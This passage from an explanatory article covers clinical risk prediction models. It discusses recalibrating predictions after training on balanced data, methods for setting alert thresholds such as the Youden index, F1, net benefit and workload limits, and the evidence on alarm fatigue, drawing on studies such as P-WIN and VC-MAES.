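If a model is trained at an event rate of 50% and used on a ward where the rate is 5%, its predictions can be corrected by subtracting the log-odds of the training rate (0) and adding those of the ward's rate (−2.94). For a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, the corrected log-odds are 0 − 0 − 2.94 = −2.94, which is a risk of 5%. The correction divides the odds of every prediction by 19.

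| Predicted risk | Predicted odds | Odds after dividing by 19 | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.053 | 5% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.21 | 17% |
| 95% | 19 | 1 | 50% |

A patient with a predicted risk of 50% has average risk for this ward, and the actual risk reaches 50% only when the predicted risk is 95%.

At the diabetes network's real event rate of 13.9%, the formula gives a correction of −1.82, close to the undersampled network's intercept of −1.83. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, the median intercepts after balancing were around −4.5 or lower at an event rate of 1%, where the formula gives −4.60, and around −2.1 or lower at 10%, where it gives −2.20.

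The formula fails when balancing also changes the mix of patients' measurements, as SMOTE does by adding synthetic patients who differ from real ones. Liu found that the formula corrected predictions after undersampling but not after SMOTE. The diabetes network shows the same pattern, since SMOTE lowered its calibration slope to 0.62 and shifting the average prediction can't correct a slope. Undersampling can also harm calibration by discarding too much data. In a dataset with only 34 positive cases, it left about 50 training examples, and ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. A model trained on an equally small balanced sample did just as badly, so most of the increase came from the loss of data.

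A network also may not fully learn the event rate in its training data, so *Prior2Posterior* (2024) proposes estimating the rate from the network's predictions instead of from event counts.

### A network that did worse than a constant guess

The August 2026 study of deaths in intensive care by Uddin and colleagues shows that balancing the training data distorts predicted probabilities and that there are limits to correcting them. They trained their graph network on batches in which about half the patients died, although only 13% died in the Boston training data as a whole. They then tested it on later Boston patients and, without retraining, on 54,696 stays at 205 other US hospitals, where 11.9% of patients died.

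In the outside hospitals, the network still ranked patients usefully, but its raw probabilities were less accurate than assigning every patient a risk of 11.9%. Their Brier score was 0.174, compared with 0.105 for the constant estimate (lower is better).

The team then used Boston patients left out of training to recalibrate the predictions with Platt scaling, which fits a new intercept and slope.

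| After recalibration | Boston | 205 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.073 to 0.085 | 0.088 |
| Calibration intercept | within 0.05 of zero | −0.08 |
| Calibration slope | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.72 |

In Boston, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.17–0.19 to 0.010–0.015. In the other hospitals, the average predicted risk was nearly right, but the predictions were too spread out, with a calibration slope of 0.72. For example, if two patients had predicted risks of 10% and 50%, the second patient's predicted odds were 9 times the first's, but the actual odds were only about 5 times as high. Assuming predicted and actual risk matched near the average of 12%, a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to an actual risk of about 36%, and a predicted risk of 2% to about 3%.

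A likely reason is that the network had less information about these patients. Staff had recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, for 65% of them, compared with 99% in Boston, and lactate for 36%, compared with 68%. Predictions based on less information should stay closer to the average, but the recalibrated network spread them as widely as was appropriate for the more complete Boston data. The slope of 0.72 also pools 205 hospitals, so it may have been considerably worse at some of them.

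Gradient-boosted trees, for which the study describes no balancing, had a Brier score of 0.086 in the outside hospitals before any recalibration. The network came close to that score only after recalibration. After the same Boston-based recalibration, the trees had a better slope than the network, at 0.84, but their intercept was −0.40, which means the true odds were about two-thirds of the predicted ones.

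### Ways to recalibrate a model

The four common methods adjust the finished model's output without changing the model. In the table, L is the log-odds of the original prediction.

| Method | New log-odds | Corrects | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept update | L + a | The average | Predictions and the total number of events |
| Platt scaling | a + b × L | The average and the spread | A small sample with individual outcomes |
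| Temperature scaling | L / T | The spread around 50% | A small sample with individual outcomes |
| Isotonic regression | A rising series of steps | Any error that keeps the order | A large sample with many events |

The intercept update needs the least data, because a hospital has to know only how many of its patients had the event, not which ones. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, this update brought the median intercepts of the balanced models back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one case where the model had too little data to fit at all.

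Platt scaling also corrects the slope, and it needs little data because it estimates only two numbers. It fits a straight line, so it can't correct a curved relationship. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) show in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that it can fail after undersampling for this reason, and they recommend using a smooth curve where a line doesn't fit.

Temperature scaling is popular for image classifiers, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that it was often the most effective calibration method for them. It suits hospital alerts less well because dividing log-odds by a number above 1 pulls every prediction towards 50% rather than towards the event rate. With T = 2, an overconfident 95% becomes 81%, which may be an improvement, but a correct 5% becomes 19%. On a ward where most patients have a low risk, temperature scaling can therefore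 correct the few high predictions only by making the many low ones less accurate. Platt scaling avoids this because its intercept can change the value towards which predictions are pulled.

Isotonic regression, which DeepMind used for its kidney injury model, doesn't assume a particular shape for the calibration curve. With rare events, its top steps are based on very few patients and may reflect chance. It also gives everyone on a step the same probability, so a threshold can't separate them. In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction*, it brought the calibration slope of an overconfident network that read notes to 1.003, but moved the slope of a second network, which read vital signs, from 0.873 to 0.827, further from the ideal of 1.

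Developers should fit whichever method they choose on patients who were not in the training data, because overconfidence is largely invisible on the training patients. These new patients should also come from the hospital that will use the model. Uddin and colleagues recalibrated their model in Boston and conclude that any new setting would need its own recalibration.

These methods all keep patients in the same order, so they cannot improve the ranking. If a model gives 20% to two patients whose true risks are 5% and 35%, both will still have the same probability after correction. One partial remedy is to recalibrate each group separately, as *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) does for each diagnosis, but every group then needs enough events of its own. Another is to address calibration during training. *CURA* (2026) does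 this for language models that read clinical notes, by adjusting each patient's predicted risk to agree with the risk among similar patients. This improved calibration on Boston records without weakening the ranking. No method can correct for outcomes that were recorded wrongly, such as sepsis that doctors missed.

### Does calibration matter if only the ranking triggers an alert?

Tweedy and colleagues consider imperfect calibration acceptable in their Philadelphia models, which gave overconfident predictions at high risks. They argue that the hospital would choose the alert threshold in advance to balance sensitivity against the number of alerts. An alert goes out when a score passes the threshold, whether a score of 0.6 means a risk of 60% or 12%.

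A hospital can choose an alert threshold without recalibrating the model. Staff can run the model without showing its alerts to clinicians, count how many alerts each threshold would produce and how many true cases it would catch, and pick one. Recalibrating the model would then change the number used as the threshold, but the same patients would be flagged. In the worked example, the balanced model with a threshold of 50% flags exactly the same patients as its corrected version with a threshold of 5%.

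Ranking is also enough when a team has time for only a fixed share of patients. In the August 2026 study, flagging the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk would have found 44 to 50% of deaths in Boston, with a PPV of 62 to 67%. In the outside hospitals, it would have found 40% of deaths, with a PPV of 48%. These figures were lower because the model ranked patients less well there, so recalibrating the predictions without changing the order of patients would not have changed them.

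The argument fails when someone sets the threshold at a chosen level of risk, for example by weighing the harm of a missed case against that of an unnecessary check. Van Calster and colleagues give an example from general practice, where doctors used a 10-year risk of 20% as the threshold for treatment to prevent heart disease. Two British models had almost the same AUROC (0.771 and 0.776), but the well-calibrated one selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other overestimated risk and selected 206. A ward that set a 20% threshold on the balanced model from the worked example would in fact alert at an actual risk of 1.3%, which is lower than its average patient's risk.

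The same problem arises when a hospital copies a threshold from elsewhere, as the spread of thresholds for Epic's second sepsis model showed.

Calibration also matters when several models share one alert threshold. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (Yuan, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) describes nine gradient-boosted models built in Toronto, each of which predicted whether one symptom would get worse after cancer treatment. When each model alerted on its own riskiest 10% of treatments, which requires only ranking, clinicians would have received an alert before 35.7% of treatments. To reduce this to 10%, the team tried a single risk threshold of 41% for all nine symptoms. This makes sense only if a 41% prediction corresponds to the same actual risk in every model. A model that overestimated risk would use up alerts needed for other symptoms. Even with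 good calibration, a shared threshold can exclude a symptom whose predicted risk never reaches it, as happened with anxiety and nausea.

A model can be well calibrated on one ward and poorly calibrated on another. Suppose patients with a score of 20% have a true risk of 20% on the medical ward but 8% on the surgical ward. The model may still rank patients well within each ward, but a shared alert threshold would send surgical nurses to patients at much lower risk than those the medical nurses see. Overall sensitivity and PPV would not reveal this, so the hospital would have to check each ward separately.

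Many systems display the predicted probability. A nurse who reads "60%" may reasonably act differently from one who reads "12%", and a doctor may discuss the figure with the family. *Development and external validation of a parsimonious lactate-to-diastolic blood pressure ratio model* describes a simple model for predicting death from septic shock. In a second group of patients, its calibration slope was 0.83 and its predictions were too high on average. The paper advises using the model only to rank patients until a hospital has recalibrated it on its own data. A hospital that follows this advice could show staff a risk category instead of a percentage, but it would still need to recount its alerts from time to time because patients and treatments change.

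## Where should the alert threshold be set?

A lower alert threshold misses fewer cases but produces more false alerts. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing a threshold for VC-MAES, a deep learning model that scores ward patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of deteriorating within six hours. The study used records of 48,790 admissions to a 708-bed Korean hospital. Several of the authors work for AITRICS, which makes the model.

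| Method | Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | Alerts per 100 patient-days | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Youden index | 15 | 78% | 1.2% | 19.2 | 255 minutes |
| Limit on workload | 29 | 59% | 2.9% | 6.4 | 219 minutes |
| Highest F1 score | 60 | 19% | 13.6% | 0.7 | 147 minutes |

If every bed were full, the hospital's staff would receive about 136 alerts a day at a threshold of 15, 45 at a threshold of 29, and 5 at a threshold of 60. The model and the patients are the same in each row, but each method allows a different number of false alerts to catch one more case.

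### What the Youden index and the F1 score assume

Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which seems to avoid any judgement about the relative harm of the two errors. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that it contains one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients deteriorate. Catching one more of them raises sensitivity by 1/10, while one more false alert lowers specificity by only 1/990. Lowering the threshold therefore raises the index as long as each extra true case brings fewer than 99 extra false alerts. For any event rate e:

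false alerts accepted per extra true case = (1 − e) / e

Choosing the threshold that maximizes the Youden index treats one missed case as equal to 1 false alert at an event rate of 50%, 4 at 20%, and 19 at 5%. A hospital that used the index for both an intensive care unit with a 20% event rate and a ward with a 5% rate would accept nearly five times as many false alerts per case on the ward, where a nurse's time is no less valuable. Smits thinks a decision maker is very unlikely to weigh the two errors so differently from one population to another. Smits adds that the index can make sense for screening a low-risk population if a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment.

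In the Korean data, only about 0.24% of scores came shortly before an event. Choosing the threshold with the Youden index therefore meant accepting roughly 400 extra false high scores for each extra true one, which is why the threshold was low.

The F1 score combines PPV and sensitivity and ignores the patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. It can be written as:

F1 = 2 × true alerts / (all alerts + all events)

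Alerting for one more patient with risk p adds an average of 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. That raises F1 only if p is more than half of the current F1. The threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the highest F1 the model can reach, so it depends on the model's accuracy. A model with a best F1 of 0.60 would alert at a 30% risk, with about two false alerts for each extra true one. VC-MAES had a best F1 of about 0.16, which corresponds to an 8% risk and 11 or 12 false high scores for each extra true one. The threshold chosen by the Youden index allowed about 35 times as many false high scores for each extra true one.

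Van Calster and colleagues argue that a target such as "catch at least 90% of cases" has no basis in decision theory, because it can require very different thresholds in different places. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts death within 30 days from the first six hours of intensive care. To catch 90% of deaths, staff would have to flag 37 of every 100 patients in a Boston database and 75 of every 100 in a database from many US hospitals.

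### Weighing benefit against harm

Decision theory starts from the consequences of a response. Let B be the benefit of responding to a patient who would otherwise deteriorate, compared with not responding. Let C be the harm of responding to a patient who would have been fine, which includes staff time, unneeded tests or drugs, and attention taken from other patients. If a patient's risk is p, responding brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. Staff should respond when the benefit is larger:

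p × B > (1 − p) × C

Moving all the terms with p to one side gives p × (B + C) > C, and so:

p > C / (B + C)

If responding to a true case does nine times as much good as a needless response does harm, the threshold is 1 / (9 + 1), or 10%.

| Benefit divided by harm (B/C) | 19 | 9 | 4 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert when risk exceeds | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

If a well-calibrated model has a threshold of 10%, more than 10% of its alerts will usually be correct, because a patient who only just triggers an alert has a 10% risk and most flagged patients have a higher risk. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancer. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 578 of 894 women, and 414 of those flagged had cancer, a PPV of 72%. If only 10% of a well-calibrated model's alerts are correct, its threshold must be below 10%.

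The rule works only if the predicted probabilities are accurate. If its model is miscalibrated, a hospital can instead choose a ratio of B to C, use its own records to add up the harm from missed cases and false alerts at each possible threshold, and pick the threshold with the lowest total. With a nine-to-one ratio, this method gave a threshold of 6% for the ovarian model instead of the rule's 10%, probably because the model underestimated risk in these women.

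### Net benefit and the decision curve

Net benefit applies the same values to a whole group of patients. If the threshold is t, then C/B equals t / (1 − t), so each false alert cancels that fraction of a true one:

net benefit = true alerts / n − (false alerts / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients. In the Yale New Haven comparison described earlier, a NEWS of 7 or more produced 3.1 true and 11.1 false alerts per 100 hospital stays. If staff would accept nine false alerts for each true one (t = 10%), the net benefit is 3.1 − 11.1/9, or about 1.9 per 100 stays. This is equivalent to catching 1.9 deteriorations per 100 stays with no false alerts.

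A decision curve plots net benefit against t and compares the model with alerting for everyone and alerting for no one. Alerting for no one always has a net benefit of zero. For this NEWS rule, the curve would pass through these points:

| Net benefit per 100 stays | t = 5% | t = 10% | t = 20% | t = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at a NEWS of 7 or more | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.3 | −1.7 |
| Alert for everyone | −0.4 | −6.0 | −19.3 | −36.3 |
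| Alert for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule is better than no alerts when t is below 22%, its PPV. If staff think the harm of a false alert is more than about a quarter of the benefit of a true alert, they would do better without the rule or with a higher NEWS threshold.

With a model that predicts probabilities, the alert threshold changes along the curve too. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* (2026) reports such a curve for a simple statistical model that predicts an inflammatory reaction after surgeons repair an aortic aneurysm with a stent graft. At a threshold of 20%, the model's net benefit was 6.7 per 100 patients, and 5.9 in a later group. A net benefit of 6.7 could come from about 10 true and 13 false alerts per 100 patients (10 − 13/4). Treating everyone as high risk had a net benefit of −4.0 at the same threshold, which implies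 that about 17% of patients had the reaction. At a threshold of 10%, treating everyone as high risk would therefore have a net benefit of about 7.6, and a model would have to exceed that to be useful.

Hospital staff should first decide how many false alerts they would accept for each true one. That ratio sets the threshold, and the net benefit curve at that threshold shows whether the model helps. Staff should not choose the threshold where the curve is highest, because each point on the curve assumes a different view of how harmful a false alert is. Net benefit tends to be highest at low thresholds because false alerts count for little there.

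### Starting from what a team can handle

Another approach is to agree how many alerts staff can respond to and use the threshold that produces that number. *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) recommends doing this with the clinical team before training the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit scores each patient six times a day, for 120 scores a day. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, staff receive six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. With a positive predictive value of 20%, about five of the six daily alerts are false.

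Suppose the unit will accept an average of no more than two alerts a day and wants at least one in three to be correct. If the model produces 120 scores a day, the unit could run it silently for 30 days, sort the 3,600 scores from highest to lowest, and use the 60th as the threshold. It would then check whether at least a third of the alerts at that threshold would have been correct (a PPV of at least 33%). If not, the unit needs a higher threshold or a better model.

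| Per day | 5% of scores trigger an alert | Limit of two alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 6 | 2 |
| PPV | 20% | 33% |
| True alerts | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| False alerts | 4.8 | 1.3 |

The limit removes about 3.5 false alerts and half a true alert a day, or 6.5 false alerts for each true one. A unit that chooses the limit is implicitly judging that losing one true alert does less harm than receiving 6.5 false ones. Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that their numbers are only illustrative, and say the right limit depends on staffing, existing workload, how urgent the event is, whether the alert interrupts people, and what happens if staff miss a case.

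Jang and colleagues took their limit of 3 to 10 alerts per 100 patient-days from three earlier papers, one of which was about bedside monitor alarms in intensive care. They did not ask the hospital's staff how many alerts they could handle. Any threshold from 23 to 39 would have met the limit, with sensitivity falling from 67% to 44% across that range. They chose 29 because they also required specificity above 95%, another statistical convention.

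The study's count of alerts is also lower than staff might experience, because it includes at most one per patient per day. Sensitivity is hard to interpret too, because the study calculated it from 7,425 "events", although only 706 admissions included a deterioration. It probably measures the share of high-risk moments that the model flagged, rather than the share of patients. The study still clearly shows how much the choice of method matters. Raising the threshold from 15 to 29 removed two-thirds of the alerts and shortened the average warning by only 36 minutes, but sensitivity fell by 20 percentage points.

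The study also reports that VC-MAES did better than NEWS and MEWS. At times when all three scores were available, and with a separate workload-based threshold for each, sensitivity was 52% for VC-MAES and 23% for NEWS. VC-MAES also produced more alerts, 9.7 per 100 patient-days compared with 7.1. The extra alerts probably explain only part of the gap in sensitivity, but a fair test would have set the thresholds so that both scores produced the same number of alerts.

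Hospitals that use the same workload limit can miss different shares of cases. In the study of deaths within 30 days of intensive care, flagging 10% of patients identified 52% of those who died in Boston but 34% in the multi-hospital database. A hospital that copies another's limit therefore needs to check how many cases it would miss among its own patients.

### How the alert curve works for P-WIN

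A more useful way to choose a threshold is to see how many events each additional alert would catch. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* for P-WIN, the gradient-boosted tree models from the Philadelphia children's intensive care unit. They simulated alerts on records from 2021 and 2022 and plotted alerts per patient-day against the share of events with an alert in the previous 24 hours.

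The table below shows three points on that curve. The last column is a rough calculation based on 504 events in 60,251 patient-days, or about 0.84 events a day in a 100-bed unit.

| Alerts per patient-day | Alerts a day in 100 beds | Events with an alert beforehand | Extra alerts per extra event caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3 | 38% | 9 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 66% | 30 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 80% | 85 |

The unit's older, rule-based warning tool needed 0.10 alerts per patient-day to catch 38% of events, so P-WIN caught as many with about a third of the alerts. But each additional event caught requires more alerts than the last. Going from 10 to 20 alerts a day would catch roughly one more event every eight or nine days, which works out to about 85 extra alerts per event. That might be worthwhile if staff only have to glance at a monitor after each alert, but probably not if they have to meet at the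 bedside.

The curve also depends on how often the model scores patients and on the refractory period, the time after an alert when it sends no further alerts. Mehta and colleagues tried scoring every 1, 2 or 12 hours, with a refractory period of 0, 12 or 24 hours. The table shows how each combination would affect a child whose score stays above the threshold for three days.

| Alerts in three days | No refractory period | 12 hours | 24 hours |
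|---|---|---|---|
| Scored every hour | 72 | 6 | 3 |
| Scored every 2 hours | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Scored every 12 hours | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Without a refractory period, hourly scoring produces 12 times as many alerts as scoring every 12 hours. With one, the difference disappears for this child, because the refractory period limits how often alerts can be sent. For patients who stay at high risk, a refractory period therefore reduces the number of alerts without reducing the number of events caught. Even if it lasted 24 hours, one of the child's alerts would fall within the day before an event.

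The danger is greater for a child whose risk rises briefly, falls, and then rises again. Suppose the first rise triggers an alert at 08:00 on Monday, a nurse finds nothing wrong, and the child's risk soon returns to normal. The child then starts to deteriorate at 22:00 and has a cardiac arrest at 09:00 on Tuesday. With a 12-hour refractory period, the model can alert again at 22:00, 11 hours before the arrest. With a 24-hour period, it cannot alert again until 08:00 on Tuesday, one hour before the arrest.

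Scoring less often also delays alerts. If the model scores only at 08:00 and 20:00, to match the unit's twice-daily safety meetings, a child who starts to deteriorate at 09:00 could have an arrest that afternoon without any alert. Hourly scoring with a 12-hour refractory period avoids this and still limits each child to two alerts a day. With this combination, P-WIN caught 80% of events at 0.20 alerts per patient-day.

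The silent live test described earlier used the threshold from that simulation and a 12-hour refractory period. It produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day, or around 20 a day with about 96 children in the unit at a time. Tweedy and colleagues also tested a higher threshold that matched the older tool's 0.12 alerts per patient-day. This cut alerts by more than 40% and reduced the share of events P-WIN detected from 73% to 61%, still far more than the older tool detected. The result supports the simulation's finding that the extra alerts from a lower threshold catch relatively few events.

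A hospital can also reduce false alerts by requiring two high scores in a row before alerting. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (Zhao, 2026) tested this with gradient-boosted trees that predict low blood pressure during surgery. For each alert rule, Zhao chose the threshold that caught the most episodes with no more than 0.25 false alerts an hour, then applied it to new patients.

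| Result in new patients | One high score | Two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per hour | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Episodes caught | 10.9% | 16.3% |
| Correct alerts | 8.2% | 14.0% |

Requiring two high scores gave better results, although it may have caught more episodes partly because it used more of the permitted false alerts. Neither rule caught many episodes, and the median warning with two high scores was only six minutes. The results also show that a limit set on one group of patients may produce a different number of alerts in another.

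### Objections to each approach

Hospitals rarely know B or C. The harm of taking a nurse away from other patients for ten minutes is hard to quantify, and trials of alerts set out to measure the benefit of responding earlier. Smits replies that decision theory needs only the ratio of the two, and that a rough judgement of which error is worse is enough to start with. Van Calster and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for a range of reasonable thresholds. For the ovarian model, the answers ran from 5% to 40%, and across that range the model had a higher net benefit than operating extensively on everyone or on no one. This method can show whether a model is worth using, but it doesn't determine which threshold to set. Clinicians accept up to 19 false alerts for each true one at a threshold of 5%, but only 1.5 at 40%.

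B is also easy to overestimate, because an alert adds little for a patient whom staff are already treating. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* (2021), a study of alerts for palliative care, assumed that some patients would receive appropriate care without an alert, which lowered its estimates of benefit. A hospital that ignores this when setting B will choose a threshold that is too low.

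B and C also differ between patients. Giving fluid quickly to someone who doesn't need it is more dangerous if they have heart failure, so C is higher. A patient who has decided against intensive care has less to gain from an alert meant to prompt a transfer there, so B is lower. A single threshold for everyone has to be based on average values of B and C. A hospital could set separate thresholds for some groups, but it would need enough events in each group to check that group's threshold.

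Even where B and C are the same, a single threshold can miss events more often in some groups than in others. In the live P-WIN test, missed events happened a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for detected events, so the models were more likely to miss children who deteriorated soon after arrival. The models also detected 83% of events in White children and 57% in Black children. With so few events, this difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but it is large enough that the hospital should check it again with more data.

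The main objection to workload limits is that staffing then determines which patients the system misses. The Toronto models of cancer symptoms are an example. When Yuan and colleagues allowed nausea alerts before 10% of treatments, the threshold was a 22.9% risk, which means accepting about 3.4 false alerts for each true one. Those alerts caught 34.5% of cases in which nausea got worse. The shared 41% threshold described earlier, which accepts only about 1.4 false alerts for each true one, produced no nausea alerts. The threshold was higher because the clinic had less time for nausea, although preventing it was just as valuable to patients.

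A fixed threshold is safer than a strict daily limit on alerts, as long as staff can call for help on days with many alerts. A threshold that gives two alerts a day on average will give more on a day when five patients deteriorate. If the hospital instead allows alerts for only the two highest scores each day, three of those five patients may get no alert, and on a quiet day staff will check two people who are probably well.

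Workload matters when setting an alert threshold because a needless response does more harm as alerts accumulate. A nurse who has already answered nine alerts may have to leave a sick patient to answer the tenth. Net benefit calculations usually assume that this harm is constant and that staff can respond to every alert. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) therefore calculate a "realized net benefit", which counts only the responses a hospital has the resources to provide. In their example of a model for intensive care admission, having only three free beds reduces the benefit. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of it, but a false positive then does more harm.

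A hospital can combine both approaches by calculating two thresholds, one from B and C and one from its staff's capacity. If capacity would allow a lower threshold than B and C justify, the hospital has no reason to use the spare capacity on needless checks. If capacity requires a higher threshold, staff ought to see the patients whose risk falls between the two thresholds but can't. Counting these patients shows managers how many people the shortage affects and helps them judge whether more staff or a quicker kind of check would be worth paying for.

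### Using more than one threshold

Hospitals could instead use tiered thresholds, with a different response at each level of risk. Each response would have its own decision threshold, because B and C in the formula depend on the response. Looking again at a patient during a routine round does little harm if it proves unnecessary, so staff might accept 19 false alerts for each true one, which gives a threshold of 5%. Calling the rapid response team takes several people away from other work, so staff might accept only four false calls for each true one, which gives a threshold of 20%. NEWS2 already has separate thresholds for urgent and emergency reviews.

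Tweedy and colleagues recommend tiered alerts for P-WIN, because a PPV of 4% may be too low for alerts that interrupt staff. Children at moderately high risk would appear on a display or be discussed at the unit's regular meetings, and only those at the highest risk would trigger an active alert. On the 2021 and 2022 records, a top tier limited to about three alerts a day in 100 beds would have come before 38% of events. A lower tier of about 20 alerts a day would have covered 80%, and most of those alerts would not have interrupted anyone.

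The lower tier helps only if someone looks at the list, and between meetings a child on it may get no extra attention. The hospital is still testing which thresholds its staff can manage, so P-WIN's results don't yet show whether tiers would work in practice. If a child moves from the lower tier to the top one, the system should alert immediately, even during the refractory period after a lower-tier notice.

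## What is alarm fatigue, and how do prediction alerts add to it?

Alarm fatigue occurs when staff respond less well to alarms and alerts because they receive many that are false or useless. It matters for prediction models because an alert can help a patient only if someone acts on it. The best-known examples involve bedside monitors, which sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a set limit. In 2010, a patient at a US hospital had a cardiac arrest after several low heart rate alarms, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them.

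Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but there were still 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 audible alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's leads, caused 45% of these alarms, so the rate for a typical patient may be quite different. Many true alarms needed no response either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm, only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more, and shorter episodes do not warrant drug treatment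 under the guidelines. These figures exclude one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Poor settings added more alarms. A patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat triggered 211 an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted the limits.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. A later study measured responses by filming 38 nurses and 100 children at a children's hospital for 551 hours. According to Becker's Hospital Review, only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that they took 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a potentially lethal rhythm, so they still distinguished urgent alarms from the rest. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would roughly triple them over eight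 hours.

### Overload and desensitisation

Researchers explain alarm fatigue in two ways. The first is overload, in which staff receive more messages than they have time to assess, so even a reliable alert may go unread on a busy shift. The second is desensitisation, in which staff learn that alerts are usually false or repeated and stop paying attention, even when they have time to read them. Sending fewer messages or adding staff should relieve overload, but reducing desensitisation requires a larger share of alerts to be worth reading.

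In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, about vaccines or diabetes tests) and 326,000 drug safety alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

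Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If the reminders themselves caused that drop, sending more of them would eventually reduce the total number accepted. The table is for a hypothetical clinician who accepts 30% of reminders when there is one per visit.

| Reminders per visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 30% | 21% | 15% | 10% | 7% |
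| Number accepted in 100 visits | 30 | 42 | 44 | 41 | 36 |

In this example, a fourth reminder does more harm than good. But the study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable.

Clinicians' acceptance of reminders did not vary with how many patients or visits they had in a year. This is evidence against the simplest form of the overload explanation, but yearly totals are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when a particular reminder appeared.

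Clinicians did become less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. About a quarter of reminders were repeats for the same clinician and patient within a year, and each rise of five percentage points in that share was associated with a 10% drop in acceptance. Ancker and colleagues treat this as evidence of overload, because clinicians must spend effort dismissing the repeats. It fits desensitisation just as well, since a clinician who has rejected a reminder once has good reason to expect the next copy to be useless. When clinicians overrode the first reminder, they overrode 88% of its repeats.

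To test desensitisation separately, the team followed six new reminders for at least six months. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. The test was small, and these clinicians already received around 4,200 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying close attention before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

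*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) describes both processes among 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some found it tiring to work out what each alert meant. Others dismissed alerts by habit, and one compared the task to "whack-a-mole". Some became more careful after making a mistake or changing roles, but tended to become less careful again later. These are personal accounts from volunteers, so they show that both processes occur but not which is more common.

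Neither explanation has a standard test. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed measure of alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a 2024 survey of 70 German nurses, found that those who worked more than eight days a month reported no more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

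Desensitisation would affect which alert threshold is best. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may respond to alerts about as often as the alerts prove right, which psychologists call probability matching. Suppose a model flags 80% of deteriorating patients with a PPV of 20%. If nurses answered 20% of its alerts, chosen at random, they would reach only 16% of deteriorating patients. If a higher threshold flagged 60% of these patients with a PPV of 40%, and nurses answered 40% of the alerts, they would reach 24%. Lowering the threshold to flag more deteriorating patients could therefore reduce the number that nurses reach. The real effect is probably smaller, because nurses can often tell which alerts are more urgent, as they did with the lethal rhythms.

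All of this evidence comes from monitor alarms, drug alerts and reminders, and it may not apply to prediction alerts, although researchers mostly assume that it does. A drug alert appears while a doctor is prescribing and identifies a specific problem, whereas a prediction alert can arrive at any time and may give only a level of risk. A nurse can check a monitor alarm by looking at the patient, but a prediction about the next 12 hours may be correct even if the patient looks well.

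### How staff respond to prediction alerts

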